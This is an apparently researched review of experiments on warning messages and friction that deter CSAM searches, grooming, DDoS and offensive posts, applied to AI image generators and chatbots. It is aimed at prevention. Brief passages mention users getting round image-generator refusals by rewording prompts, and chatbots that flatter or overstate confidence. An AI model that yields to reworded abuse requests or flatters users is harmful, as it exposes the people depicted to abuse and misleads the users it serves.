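*Reducing sexual predation and victimization through warnings and awareness among high-risk users* (Takano, Nishiguchi and Toriumi, 2025) reports a randomized trial in Japan that measured actual rule-breaking on Pigg Party, an app in which people chat through cartoon avatars. About 65% of its players are teenagers. The researchers worked with the company that runs the app, which wanted to reduce violations related to sexual grooming, such as asking for personal details, a date or sexual photos.

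A machine learning model used two weeks of social activity to estimate each player's risk of breaking these rules or being targeted by someone who did. The company randomly split the player base in half. Each day from February to June 2022, it sent a message to up to 200 of the riskiest players in one half and sent nothing to equally risky players in the other. In total, the two groups included nearly 26,000 high-risk players. The message told players that their way of playing "may involve you in trouble", said that their behavior resembled that of people who had been in trouble before, and listed three rules about contact details, meetings and pictures.

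Women who received the Pigg Party message committed fewer violations and were less often the target of one, and the effect lasted 12 weeks. The effect on men was limited, which is discouraging for AI image tools because AI Forensics found that 83% of the people asking Grok for images in its sample appeared to be male. Men on GetFit did respond to warnings, though, so the wording or timing may matter more than the user's sex. The Pigg Party message contained no threat, and players received it because of a pattern in their behavior, not when they were about to break a rule.

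Players who received the message used the app on about as many days afterwards as those who didn't, which should interest companies that worry about annoying their customers.

### Google's new message

Since November 2013, Google has shown a box above the results of searches that appear to be looking for CSAM. By early 2025, it appeared for about 20 million queries a month, including some from people who were only looking for news stories. In most countries, the original box mainly told people how to report illegal material. In February 2025, Google replaced it in 11 countries with a box warning that CSAM is illegal and harmful and has serious consequences. In nearly all of those countries, the new box also links to confidential help for people worried about their own behavior.

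Umbach, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search*, measured how often people who had made one such search made another in the same session, meaning a more or less continuous run of activity. Google hadn't assigned the new box at random, so they used the same kind of comparison as the study of gun sentences in Richmond, which is called difference-in-differences:

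effect = (rate after − rate before, where the box changed) − (rate after − rate before, elsewhere)

For example, if repeat searching fell from 50% to 45% where the box changed and from 50% to 49% elsewhere, the estimated effect would be a fall of 4 percentage points. The main analysis compared about 697,000 sessions from nine countries that got the new box with about 372,000 from Austria, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland. The estimated effect was a fall of 3.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 5.0), or about one fewer session with a repeat search for every 26 sessions.

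This result compares a new message with an old one. The five comparison countries had no box before or after the change, and were used only to estimate how searching would have changed anyway. The 3.8 points therefore exclude whatever the old box was already preventing, so they don't contradict the much larger drop on GetFit, where the comparison was with no warning. We also can't tell from this result which part of the redesign mattered, because Google changed the wording, layout and links together.

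Umbach and colleagues had only three weeks of earlier data to check that the two groups of countries had been following the same trend. When they used only European countries, the fall was larger, at 5.6 points. They also compared people who used different languages within the same countries, but these language groups had already been on different trends before the change, so the comparison gave no usable answer. In the fifth week, the arrest of a former Danish politician over CSAM probably led many people to search once out of interest in the news, which made it look as if deterrence had improved in Denmark without any box.

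People clicked a link to help in only 0.73% of sessions, or about 5,000 sessions in the sample. This click-through rate measures interest in help, not whether people stopped searching, since someone can close the browser in alarm without clicking anything. In the UK, where the old box already had a help button, clicks rose from 0.5% of sessions in the month before the redesign to 1.7% in the month after. Helpline websites in five countries also got more visitors, from about one extra a day in Ireland to 33 in the UK and perhaps 58 in Germany, where other publicity made the estimate unreliable.

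Several of the researchers work for Google, and outsiders can't check the data because Google keeps its search logs private. The logs also end with the session, so a person who gave up looks the same as one who continued on another site or came back the next day. Still, this is the best evidence from people who were trying to find CSAM, and it suggests that changing a warning's content can make a small difference.

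### Pornhub's warning and chatbot

*reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024) reports that in 82% of Pornhub sessions where a warning appeared, there were no further searches for CSAM. This is the most widely repeated figure about warnings, but it is repeated as a percentage of people rather than sessions.

From February 2021, anyone in the UK who searched Pornhub for a banned term saw a page with a warning and a link to Stop It Now, a helpline run by the child protection charity the Lucy Faithfull Foundation. From March 2022, the page also had a simple chatbot called reThink. Between May 2022 and April 2023, 2,178,513 sessions triggered at least one warning, and almost 82% of these triggered exactly one.

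A session in this study was whatever a cookie in one browser recorded. It could last minutes or months, but most lasted less than a day. A man who opened a private window on ten nights, and each night made one forbidden search and saw one warning, would produce ten sessions. All ten would count among the 82%, although the warnings never stopped him from coming back.

*Chatbots and warning messages* (Smith, 2024), the Lucy Faithfull Foundation's own account of the project, explains that the data can't track individual people, and the foundation's *Chatbot* page also refers to "82% of sessions". Other sources have been less careful. WIRED's headline, *A Pornhub Chatbot Stopped Millions From Searching for Child Abuse Videos*, treats sessions as people, and Umbach and colleagues' paper on Google gives the figure as 82% of users.

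A more serious problem is that every one of these sessions included a warning, so nobody knows how many would have contained only one such search without it. Some people try a search once out of curiosity, and others type an ambiguous term while looking for something legal and then move on. The warning had no effect if 82% of sessions would have had a single forbidden search anyway, but a large effect if only 50% would have. Scanlan and colleagues had asked for data from before the first warning in February 2021, but the data they received started that July. People who switched to a term that wasn't on the banned list also count as having stopped.

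They did find that the share of searches triggering a warning fell over the two years they could observe. This may be partly due to the warnings, as they argue, but many other things can change on a website in two years. They also compared three Julys:

| Month | What users saw | Searches that triggered a warning |
|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | Warning only | 0.101% |
| July 2022 | Warning and chatbot | 0.080% |
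| July 2023 | Warning, chatbot switched off | 0.088% |

The pattern is what one would expect if the chatbot helped, but Pornhub had also reworded the warning in May and June 2023. When the chatbot returned that August, the rate was no different from that in the original warning-only period. The comparison also tests only the effect of adding a chatbot to a warning, so it can't show what the warning itself achieved.

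The chatbot appeared about 2.8 million times. It led to 1,656 requests for information, 490 visits to the Stop It Now website (about one for every 5,700 appearances) and at least 68 calls or chats with the helpline. Some people replied angrily that they had done nothing wrong. Some of them were making excuses, but others may have been telling the truth, since the banned list included ambiguous terms.

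Interviews with offenders can show that warnings fail to stop some people, but not how often they fail. In *Pathways and Prevention for Indecent Images of Children Offending*, most participants had never come across an online warning. Those who had seen one got past it easily, and one recalled, "I carried on." These men had all been arrested, and anyone who saw a warning early on and stopped for good would be unlikely to appear in such a study.

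A small group of researchers did much of this work. Several members of the GetFit team evaluated the Pornhub project, and two of them also worked on the Google study. In *Online Warning Messages for CSAM Prevention*, a review of research and practice, Insoll, Scanlan and colleagues (2025) called warnings promising but found that research gaps remain.

### The missing trial

No published trial appears to have tested misuse warnings on an AI chatbot, an image generator or a "nudify" tool. *Think Twice Before You Search* covers a similar subject, but it examines messages meant to deter people from searching for intimate images shared without consent, including AI-generated ones, rather than from making them. The reThink chatbot was not such a test either, because it delivered a warning on a pornography site and all its replies were written in advance. The Lucy Faithfull Foundation wants to develop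 a version that uses generative AI, but it would still deliver warnings to people on other sites.

A company could run the missing trial fairly cheaply. It would block forbidden requests from everyone, show a warning to a random half of the people who made one, and count how many tried again over the next month. If half of them normally try again, the company would need roughly 2,400 users in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a drop of four percentage points, about the size of Google's. Large AI products could reach that number quickly, and nobody would receive a harmful image in the trial. Umbach and colleagues recommend that companies introduce warnings in a way that allows randomized trials, which Google had not done.

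### From search engines to AI

Without such a trial, the case for warnings on AI products is an inference from search engines and pornography sites. It depends on four premises:

1. The user's intention is as clear in a prompt as in a search.
2. The warning reaches the user while they are still deciding.
3. Users believe that someone could trace them.
4. A user who meets a warning or a block gives up.

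A prompt can show intent even more clearly than a search. Google's software flags searches that combine a sexual term with a reference to a child, and it still catches people looking for the news. Someone who uploads a photo and asks for the clothes to be removed leaves little doubt about what they want. Image software can't determine whether the person in the photo agreed, or is the user, but a warning can raise that question without accusing anyone. Requests for text are much harder to judge. An email that imitates a bank could be for fraud or for staff training, and a fraudster can claim it's for training. The first premise is therefore reasonable for sexual images but doubtful for scams and malware.

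An AI product has a technical advantage over a search engine because it can hold back the picture until the user has read the warning. But a late warning is also a bigger problem for an AI product. The Google study measured whether people searched a second time, and a person looking for a collection of images may need many searches. The student needs only one picture of the classmate, so a warning that arrives after the first successful request comes too late to prevent most of the harm, even if the student never makes another request.

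Users may also have made up their minds before they reach the prompt. The men on GetFit were reading about fitness when they noticed an advertisement. Similarly, the people who asked Grok to undress women were mostly replying to pictures they had just come across on X. Somebody who has already looked for an undressing app, chosen one and selected a photo would probably be less swayed by a warning than the men on GetFit were.

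Fear of being traced seems to have mattered in the earlier studies. Some people who called Stop It Now after a warning on Pornhub feared they were on a watch list or would go to prison. In principle, AI companies can trace their users more easily than a fitness website can, because many have signed in or paid. But deterrence depends on the risk users perceive. According to Tech Policy Press' *New study examines features and policies for 29 AI undressing apps*, all but one of the 29 apps had a privacy policy, and these typically promised to store images only for a limited time or to delete them after download. Users who trust that promise have less reason to fear a warning, and people who run a model on their own computer have even less.

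Many Grok users made their requests publicly, from public accounts. CIR's *Grok'd* reports that investigators found full or partial location data for 20 of the accounts that abused Grok most often. These users either didn't expect anyone to trace them or didn't think it would matter if someone did. A warning could correct the first belief, but only police and courts can do much about the second. Laws on sexual images of adults also vary more between countries than laws on CSAM, so a warning that threatens arrest may be accurate in some countries but not others.

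Adolescents may be especially hard to frighten with warnings. Prichard and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Zaikina-Montgomery in which adolescents thought less of the warning "police may be called" than adults did. The warning concerned legal pornography, so the adolescents had good reason not to believe it. Prichard and colleagues expect 15- to 17-year-olds to respond better to a plain and accurate statement of the law, but they couldn't test this because ethical and legal rules kept minors out of their experiment.

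The weakest premise is that the user gives up. Even on GetFit, 43% of the men who saw the text tried to enter, and some who turned back may have gone elsewhere. AI products also give people more reason to try again. When Google filters the results of a search for CSAM, rewording the query is unlikely to produce much. Image generators refuse less consistently, as users complained on Reddit. If the filter is easy to get around, a student who sees a warning may only learn to rephrase, whereas a reliable filter would leave nothing to gain from another attempt.

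The earlier studies apply best to people who make a sexual request on impulse, on a mainstream product that can identify them and reliably blocks the image. A clear warning would probably stop some of them, but nobody knows whether it would stop one in six or one in a hundred. The studies offer little guidance about people who have sought out an undressing app, and the makers of those apps have no commercial reason to try a warning.

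### Calls to require warnings

Some campaigners want governments to make warnings compulsory without waiting for more trials. The Internet Watch Foundation's *IWF Response to DSIT Consultation* (2026), sent to the British government in May, lists compulsory deterrence messages among the three technical measures that would do most to disrupt the spread of CSAM. It says that Ofcom, which enforces the UK's Online Safety Act, requires such messages only from large search services. The charity wants every platform the Act regulates, including encrypted ones, to show them at the moment of risk. It argues that this would be fairer, partly because many existing measures expect children to protect themselves, while a warning addresses the person about to do harm.

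For searches that clearly seek CSAM, this is a reasonable demand. The act is a serious crime, messages cost little to show, and both the randomized experiments and the Google study suggest that they deter people. The charity overstates the evidence when it treats voluntary use by platforms as clear proof that messages work, because those platforms have rarely measured what would have happened without them. Its answers on AI chatbots focus on age limits and restricting features for children, and do not cite any test of a warning on a chatbot.

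AI companies already show some warnings without any such law, but the policy notices that OpenAI and Anthropic describe mainly tell the student that the company objects. Google's search box covers the law, the harm to victims and where to find help. It is the only one of these messages for which a company has published measurements of the effect on users. If governments extend the duty to AI products, they could require companies to test their messages on randomly chosen users and publish the results.

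## What a warning should say

The Google study doesn't show which words made the difference. A warning to the student with the image generator could threaten a penalty ("making this picture is a crime"), describe the harm ("she could be humiliated"), offer help ("worried about what you look at online?") or answer an excuse ("posting a photo isn't agreeing to this"). Researchers have tested all four, but mostly by counting clicks on a link or asking people what they would do, and the message that draws the most clicks may not stop the most people.

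### Eight messages on a dark-web search engine

The largest comparison took place on Ahmia, a search engine for the dark web. People reach the dark web through Tor, a network that hides their identity. Ahmia blocks searches containing any of 1,281 terms associated with CSAM and shows a page offering help instead of results. *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking* (Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues, 2026) covers 140 days in 2025, during which Ahmia blocked 3.1 million searches, 16% of the total.

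For the first 70 days, people saw Ahmia's old page. For the next 70, they saw one of nine messages with a link to ReDirection, an anonymous self-help program. Eight of the messages covered four themes, each with a negative version that stressed a risk or obstacle and a positive version that stressed what getting help could do. The ninth was neutral and only described the program.

In each ten-day cycle, the software showed each of the nine messages alone for one day and chose among them at random on the remaining day. The seven days of random selection produced 162,873 warnings, or about 18,000 per message.

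| Theme | Negative version | Positive version | Click-through rate on random days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Searching and viewing add to the harm to children | Getting help is a way to stop the harm | About 20% for the negative version, the highest of all |
| Law | You risk arrest and could lose your job | Getting help may reduce these risks | In between |
| Control | Don't dwell on what keeps you from getting help | Getting help is easier than you think | In between |
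| Distress | Searching is likely to cause shame, guilt and anxiety | Getting help can take these feelings away | About 13% for the weaker version, the lowest of the eight |
| Neutral | (one version only) | | 12.2% |

All eight messages beat the neutral one. The positive harm message did about as well as those on law and control, or somewhat better. Ó Ciardha and colleagues express the differences as odds ratios, from 1.12 for the weakest message to 1.76 for the strongest, and the percentages for those two messages come from a conversion:

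odds of a click = rate / (1 − rate)

The negative harm message received about 196 clicks per 1,000 displays, compared with 122 for the neutral message. The neutral message's click rate of 12.17% corresponds to odds of 0.139. Multiplying those odds by the odds ratio of 1.76 gives 0.244, which corresponds to a rate of 19.6%. This conversion is approximate because the odds ratios also adjust for differences between days.

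Ahmia doesn't track individuals, so someone who made 20 forbidden searches on a random day counts 20 times and probably saw several of the messages. This makes the results less certain than if each warning had gone to a different person. The gap between the strongest message and the neutral one is still too large to be chance. The gaps between negative and positive versions were small, with overlapping margins of error. Earlier research on seeking help had suggested that positive wording would do better, but here it did slightly worse, if there was any difference.

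### Why clicks nearly doubled

The share of warnings that led to a click rose from 8.73% under the old page to 15.67% under the new messages. *Preventive Pathways* (2026), a report by Protect Children, the Finnish organization that led the project, attributes this increase to redesigning and rotating the messages. Much of the increase may have had little to do with the messages' content.

The old page was a stack of boxes with a survey invitation, two links to ReDirection and a link to other services. The new page had a single panel about ReDirection, with the survey below. Even the neutral message, which contained almost no persuasion, had a rate of 12.17% in the new layout. That is 3.4 points above the old rate, about half of the total 6.9-point rise.

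The layout's effect may be even larger than that, because the old page's text may have been more persuasive than the neutral message. Its text included a question about whether people were struggling and an assurance that the program was secure, anonymous and free. Novelty could also have helped, because the old text was the same every day and people tend to stop noticing a warning they see repeatedly. However, clicks did not appear to fall over the 70 days.

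The random days avoid these problems because only the words differed between messages. A police operation that frightened Ahmia's users that week, for example, would have affected all nine messages equally. This comparison is the best evidence that wording matters. The near-doubling shows the combined effect of new wording, a simpler page and rotation.

### Clicking is not stopping

Forbidden searches made up 15.8% of all searches on Ahmia both before and after the new messages were introduced. On days when the site showed only one message, no message was followed by detectably more or fewer forbidden searches than the neutral one. The new messages sent more people toward help but had no visible effect on how much people searched.

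Ó Ciardha and colleagues suggest that CSAM searches on Ahmia had little room to fall further, because they had already dropped by 57.7% between 2017 and 2024. This isn't very convincing, since the site was still blocking about 22,000 searches a day. A better reason for caution is that the study could have missed a real effect. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the odds of a forbidden search ran from a 25% fall to a 13% rise. Without records of individuals, nobody can tell whether the people who clicked used the program or searched less afterwards.

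Click-through rates also depend heavily on the setting. The Lucy Faithfull Foundation (2026) reports that people have viewed its messages more than 70 million times in two years and clicked through nearly 700,000 times, a rate of about 1%. Safeline quotes Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics as saying this "seems low". Ahmia's rate was far higher even with a neutral message, perhaps because people there saw an offer of help instead of search results.

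The honeypot experiments measured whether warnings stopped people, and legal messages did slightly better. In the 2024 trial by Prichard and colleagues, about 35% of the men who saw a legal warning tried to enter the fake pornography site. The odds ratios imply rates of about 40% and 47% for the two messages that offered therapeutic help. With 474 men in four groups, these differences could be due to chance, so an offer of help may stop people about as well as a legal threat. Adding a picture to the warning made no difference.

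CrimeSolutions reports that more men turned back in the team's earlier trial when a warning said that viewing the material "may be illegal in some countries and lead to arrest." Messages about harm, including harm to the viewer, had smaller effects that were not statistically reliable. So legal messages did best when researchers counted people who left, while harm messages did best when they counted clicks for help. The sites also differed, and a threat of arrest is less believable on Tor, where users are hard to trace, than on an Australian fitness website.

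### What people say about warnings

Protect Children also surveyed more than 6,000 people who search for CSAM. Of those who had seen a warning, 17% said they had clicked for help or information, and three in four said they had reflected on their behavior or changed it. The last figure is hard to use because it combines reflection with change, and someone can reflect on a warning and keep searching. People who agree to take such a survey are probably also more reflective than most. But the survey, like the interviews with arrested offenders, probably missed people whom a warning had stopped for good.

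Ó Ciardha, Ildeniz and Ruisch asked participants to rank possible warnings for ordinary search engines, in an unpublished study that Ó Ciardha and colleagues summarize. Participants thought messages about the law would best deter people, and messages about accessible help and personal benefit would best encourage them to seek help. The legal part fits the honeypot results, but the part about help doesn't fit the Ahmia results, where the messages about distress drew the fewest clicks of the eight and a message about harm drew the most.

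One possible reason is that people ranking messages calmly consider what ought to persuade somebody, whereas Ahmia's users were in the middle of a search. The two groups may also differ in how committed they are to finding CSAM. Either way, an AI company that asks a panel of users which warning sounds best could easily choose the wrong one.

### Ads against attacks on game servers

A distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack floods a website or game server with traffic until it stops working. Gamers can rent such attacks for as little as $15 a month, and many who start doing so don't know it is illegal. In *Alerting Consciences to Reduce Cybercrime*, Moneva, Leukfeldt and Klijnsoon (2022) showed Google ads to people in the Netherlands who searched for phrases such as "how to DDoS". They based the ads on "removing excuses", an idea from situational crime prevention.

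| Headline | Approach | Click-through rate |
|---|---|---|
| "DDoS ruins it for everyone" | Social | 9.3% |
| "A DDoS attack is illegal" | Legal | 7.6% |
| "Do you want to DDoS a game?" | Informative | 7.0% |
| "Play fair; losers do DDoS" | Suggesting an alternative | 5.4% |

Moneva and colleagues think the social ad did best because it made readers imagine their friends' disapproval. But under the headline, readers were asked whether they wanted their friends to be unable to play "because you play a prank?" That question describes harm to people the reader knows and answers the excuse that the attack is only a prank, so the ad is closer to Ahmia's harm messages than the label "social" suggests.

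Google rotated the ads but didn't assign them at random, and it showed the social ad at the top of the results more than twice as often as the least popular one. The ads may therefore have reached different kinds of people. About 85% of those who clicked left the linked page immediately, whether the police or a gaming league had endorsed the page. Someone who read "A DDoS attack is illegal" and immediately gave up would count as a failure.

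It is unclear whether such ads reduce attacks. Attacks in the UK stopped growing while the National Crime Agency ran similar ads in 2017 and 2018, but they didn't level off in comparable countries. In *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks*, Moneva and Leukfeldt (2023) examined seven campaigns from 2021 and 2022. They concluded that the evidence is inconclusive and that police will probably need better arguments to justify the ads.

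### Do harm messages work by removing an excuse?

Neutralization theory offers a simple explanation for Ahmia's results, but the evidence doesn't fully fit it. On this account, people who search for CSAM tell themselves that looking hurts nobody, and a message that contradicts this brings back their guilt. Searches should then have fallen, but Ó Ciardha and colleagues detected no fall. The two messages that explicitly mentioned guilt also drew the fewest clicks of the eight, although telling people that they feel guilty doesn't give them a reason to feel guilty.

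Many of the people who clicked may never have denied the harm. According to Ó Ciardha and colleagues, a considerable proportion of people who view CSAM say they want to change. If a man already believes he is harming children and wishes he could stop, the message has no excuse to remove, but it may prompt him to act on that belief. The researchers also suspect that people who go to the trouble of using the dark web have fewer justifications available than those who search casually elsewhere.

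The researchers' explanation is that messages about harm or the law interrupt a search by catching people's attention. Length may matter too. Excluding the sentence that all eight messages shared, the English version of the message that worked best had 20 words, the fewest of the eight, while the two distress messages had 30 and 34. Length can't explain everything, since the neutral message was also short and did worst.

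Ahmia's results are consistent with neutralization theory but hardly test it, because nobody knows what the users believed before they saw the message. To test it properly, researchers would need to identify the excuse each person uses, then show some people an answer to that excuse and others an answer to a different one.

### Answering the excuse directly

Researchers in workplace computer security have come closer to such a test. Employees often excuse weak passwords by saying nobody will get hurt or they have no time to memorize a better one. In 2013, Barlow and colleagues asked people about imagined situations in which an employee might break a password policy. Messages that answered excuses reduced people's stated intention to break the policy about as much as messages that threatened penalties, and positive and negative wording worked equally well. However, *Can Individuals' Neutralization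 Techniques Be Overcome?* (Siponen, Puhakainen and Vance, 2020) points out that Barlow and colleagues didn't measure whether the participants used such excuses themselves.

In *Don't Even Think About It!*, Barlow, Warkentin and colleagues (2018) gave full-time workers one to three short statements before a similar scenario. A statement explaining why the policy mattered slightly reduced intentions to break it. Saying that other employees wouldn't break it had no effect. A statement rebutting excuses reduced intentions strongly, and it was the only one that worked when the scenario itself suggested an excuse.

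That last result is the best support so far for matching the message to the excuse. If people already have a reason why a rule doesn't apply to them, more information about the rule may not change their minds. But the researchers knew which excuse to answer because they had supplied it, and the participants only said what they would do.

Siponen and colleagues tried a longer treatment at an energy company's office in the United Arab Emirates. Two groups of employees attended almost identical 90-minute training sessions on passwords, but in one session the trainer also argued against eight common excuses. Afterwards, that group was less willing to use five of the eight, including denial of injury and the defence of necessity, and intended more strongly to use good passwords. Its willingness to use excuses such as "other people's passwords are worse" and "I'm entitled to choose my own" didn't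 change reliably.

Employees chose a session to suit their schedules, so they weren't randomly assigned to groups, and only 21 were in the comparison group. They also filled in the questionnaire before leaving the room where a trainer had just told them these excuses were unacceptable, so some may have learned which answers to give without changing their minds. The improvement seemed to last three weeks, but only 20 people answered the follow-up, all from the group that had heard the arguments, and nobody checked any passwords.

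Both groups learned a quick way to make a password that is easy to remember but hard to guess. In the treatment group, the trainer presented it as a reply to the excuse "I don't have time." A warning that only says "lack of time is no excuse" doesn't save the person any time.

Some employees who explain a security breach may not be making excuses. In a thesis on these explanations, Vestman (2020) found that employees don't necessarily use neutralization to justify breaches. If a security rule makes a job impossible, rewriting the rule will do more good than rebutting complaints about it.

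### When a warning provokes defiance

Reactance is the resistance people feel when a message threatens their freedom to choose. According to *The Following Message Might Make You Mad* (2011), reactance can make persuasion fail or backfire. For example, a user who was only mildly curious about what an image generator would do might read "You must stop now" and try again to show that nobody can tell them what to do.

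Whitman, Murad and Cox studied this with messages against film and television piracy. The Next Web's *Anti-piracy campaigns encourage piracy in men* (2024) reports that 962 adults saw threatening messages from real campaigns. Women's intentions to pirate fell by 52%, while men's rose by 18%. PsyPost's *Psychological reactance* notes that all the participants were in the UK and reported only intentions. Whitman attributed the men's response to evolution, but a survey of intentions can't establish that.

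The legal warning on the fitness website sent fewer men to the fake pornography site, which suggests that threats don't generally provoke men. People may be readier to defy a warning about piracy because many don't think piracy is seriously wrong and don't expect to be caught. On Ahmia, even the blunt legal message got more clicks than the neutral one, although the data there wouldn't distinguish people who left in anger from people who left quietly.

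Reactance is probably a greater danger with AI users who see the provider's rules as illegitimate. One participant in Mink and colleagues' study took pride in breaking a model's restrictions, and might be just as proud of receiving a threatening notice. These users may respond better to a reason they already accept, such as the need for a real person's consent, than to a reminder of the company's terms.

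*The Following Message Might Make You Mad* describes two established ways to reduce reactance: softer language and a closing line that restores the reader's freedom, such as "the choice is yours". That line would be absurd after a warning about abusing a child or a classmate, but the warning can still offer another option, such as editing a picture of someone who has agreed to it.

### Candidate wordings for AI products

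Nobody appears to have tested messages that answer AI users' excuses. The wordings below are guesses based on the excuses users gave and on the workplace experiments.

| Excuse | Type of excuse | Candidate wording (untested) |
|---|---|---|
| "It's only a joke" | Denial of injury | "A fake sexual picture can humiliate someone even when everyone knows it's fake." |
| "Nobody will see it" | Denial of injury | "Many people would object to this picture even if you never shared it." |
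| "He deserved it" | Denial of the victim | "Whatever happened between you, you need this person's consent." |
| "She put her photos online" | Denial of the victim | "Posting a photo isn't agreeing to a sexual version of it." |
| "No real child is involved" | Denial of the victim | "Tools that make these pictures may have learned from photos of real abuse." |
| "I'm just testing the model" | Curiosity as an excuse | "Found a weakness? Report it here. You don't need a real person's photo." |
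| "I have no time to write this essay" | Defence of necessity | "Short of time? Get help with an outline, or ask your teacher for an extension." |

None of these warnings repeats the excuse in order to refute it. Saying "'It's only a joke' is no excuse" would give the careless student a justification they hadn't thought of. The warnings also don't call the user an abuser, because that could provoke defiance.

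The harder problem is choosing which excuse a warning should address, because an image generator can't detect whether someone wants a nude picture as a joke or for revenge. A warning about the wrong excuse might seem irrelevant, and even if it addresses the right one, people can still find another excuse.

Instead of choosing one theme, a provider could cover several in the same warning, as the Lucy Faithfull Foundation already does. According to Gaydio's *More than 70 million warnings sent*, the foundation's warning appears on ChatGPT, search engines and social media, and tells people that the behavior is a crime, that it harms children and has consequences, and that help is available. Ó Ciardha and colleagues don't know whether combining themes works better than using one, and people may skip parts of a longer message.

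A randomized trial could settle which wording works better. If about half of users normally try again after a block, detecting a difference of two percentage points in that rate would require testing each wording on roughly 10,000 users.

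## Delays, confirmations and other friction

Some of the men who turned back at GetFit's warning page may have left because it was an extra page to get past, regardless of what it said. Designers use the term "friction" for a step or delay added between wanting to do something and doing it.

Friction can work in two ways. It adds effort, so people who only slightly want something don't bother, and it gives people who are angry or excited time to calm down or think of an objection. The effort can deter people regardless of what they believe, but the time helps only if they have something to reconsider. Idris, who accepted that some sexual fakes are harmful, might have used a pause to think about the friend in his pictures. Deon, who saw nothing wrong with editing a woman's OnlyFans photos, would probably just have waited.

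Researchers can partly tell these effects apart. If friction works only through effort, a blank page should work as well as a thoughtful message, and people should return to their old behavior once the obstacle is gone. If friction makes people reconsider, some should behave differently next time, before anything interrupts them.

### Six forms of friction

The examples below show what the student might see after uploading a classmate's photo to an image generator.

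| Form | Example | What it mainly adds |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupting page | A full-screen message to close before continuing | A pause and a little effort |
| Forced wait | A "continue" button that doesn't work for 30 seconds | Time |
| Confirmation | "Has this person agreed to this edit?" | A decision, and sometimes a lie |
| Retyping | A box where the student must type "I have this person's consent" | Effort and a more explicit lie |
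| Typed reason | An empty box asking what the picture is for | Effort and an explanation |
| Usage limit | No more edits today after three blocked requests | A cost for trying again |

Delays, confirmations and other friction should not replace a block when the request is clearly for a sexual image of a classmate. From a "continue" button, the student would learn that anyone patient enough can have the picture. Friction makes more sense when software can't tell whether a request is harmful, such as a request to put the person in a photo into swimwear when that person may be the user. Friction can also make it harder for users to keep trying after a block.

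Suppose a filter misses one in ten reworded requests. A student who tries three times has a 27% chance of getting a picture (1 − 0.9³), and one who tries 20 times has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰). A limit of three attempts would therefore make a large difference even with the same filter. In practice, the attempts aren't independent, because the student learns from each refusal. If the limit is daily, the student can also try again the next day.

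### Full-page and inline warnings

Some of the best evidence that interruption matters comes from warnings about false news. In *Adapting Security Warnings to Counter Online Disinformation*, Kaiser, Wei and colleagues (2020) asked 40 students to look up facts on Google. In two of the four searches, one source had a warning. Half the students saw an inline warning, an icon and a line of text beside the search result. The other half saw a full-page warning after they clicked the result.

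Students continued past the inline warning in 33 of 40 cases and past the full-page warning in 18 of 40. Of the 20 students shown the inline warning, 13 said afterwards that they hadn't been aware of a warning about disinformation, and all 13 had continued both times. Everyone noticed the full-page warning, but seven of the 20 thought it was about a virus or a similar threat and quickly went back without reading it.

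In a second experiment, with 238 people recruited online, Kaiser and colleagues compared full-page warnings with no warning. People visited another source in 86% of searches with a warning and 19% of those without. Some of the eight warning designs explained what disinformation is, while the bluntest showed a skull and crossbones and said only "WARNING: This website is dangerous." Hardly anyone who saw the blunt warning understood that it was about false information. Yet among liberals, it led to a visit to another source 85% of the time, compared with 87% for the clearest design. More frightening warnings didn't have a detectably larger effect either.

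Kaiser and colleagues suspected that friction was the main cause, because people who meet an obstacle may take another route without thinking about its message. They didn't test this, since every interrupting page participants saw had a warning on it. The least informative design was also among the most frightening, so people may have responded to that design out of fear and to another because they understood the warning.

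The 86% figure is also a poor guide to misuse. People could easily avoid the flagged site because other results on the same page answered their question. The student wants a picture of one particular classmate, and no harmless result can replace it. Full-page browser warnings about malware succeed for a similar reason, as few people want malware on their computers.

Inline messages in chatbots have had little visible effect on behavior so far. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) tested a browser extension that flags problems such as flattery or overconfidence by the chatbot, without blocking anything. Forty-five frequent chatbot users tried it for two weeks. Nearly all said they had become more aware of possible harms from AI, but this didn't necessarily change what they did. The study mostly examined chatbots' faults rather than users' misconduct. Still, a company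 that puts its rule on consent in small type beside the prompt box shouldn't expect the message to change users' behavior much.

### Asking people to reconsider before they share

Facebook tested a message that interrupted people when they tried to share links that mentioned COVID-19. It gave some information about the linked website and offered two buttons, "Continue" and "Go back". *Informative Integrity Frictions in Social Networks* (Garcia-Pueyo, Guthrie and colleagues, 2022), a paper by Facebook employees, reports that people cancelled 45.8% of these shares but pressed "Go back" only 4.5% of the time. In the other cancellations, they clicked outside the box, which closed it and ended the attempt to share. Some of them had probably changed their minds, and others may have been trying to get rid of the box. The paper doesn't report how many then shared the link on a second try.

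The group that got the message saw 12.9% less confirmed misinformation among health links, but only 1.5% fewer health links overall. The message appeared on accurate and false links alike, so the larger fall for misinformation suggests that some people used the information about the website. False stories may instead depend more on sharing than accurate ones do, in which case anything that slows sharing would reduce them most.

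Twitter came closer to testing reconsideration in early 2021, when it randomly assigned 219,052 users who had written an offensive reply to see a prompt or not. The prompt showed them the reply before it was posted, asked if they wanted to review it, and let them send, edit or delete it. Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico (2021), who report the experiment in *Reconsidering Tweets*, wanted to reach people in a "hot state", who write in anger and may regret it later.

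Users who could get the prompt sent 6.4% fewer offensive replies over six weeks than users who couldn't (5.80 each compared with 6.20). They sent about as many replies overall, so the prompt didn't drive them out of conversations. When they saw it, they sent 69% of the replies unchanged, cancelled 9% and edited 22%. In a sample of 100 edits, 37 made the reply less offensive, 60 left it equally offensive and three made it worse. Eighteen only disguised a swear word, for example with asterisks.

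Adding the cancelled replies to those that people toned down gives the share of prompts that improved matters:

0.09 + (0.22 × 0.37) = 0.17, or 17%

The overall reduction was smaller partly because the prompt didn't cover every offensive reply. Twitter showed it at most twice a day, for example. Users in the control group wrote about two replies each that qualified for a prompt, but sent about six that Twitter's software rated as offensive. If the prompt improved 17% of a third of the replies, we would expect an overall reduction of about 6%.

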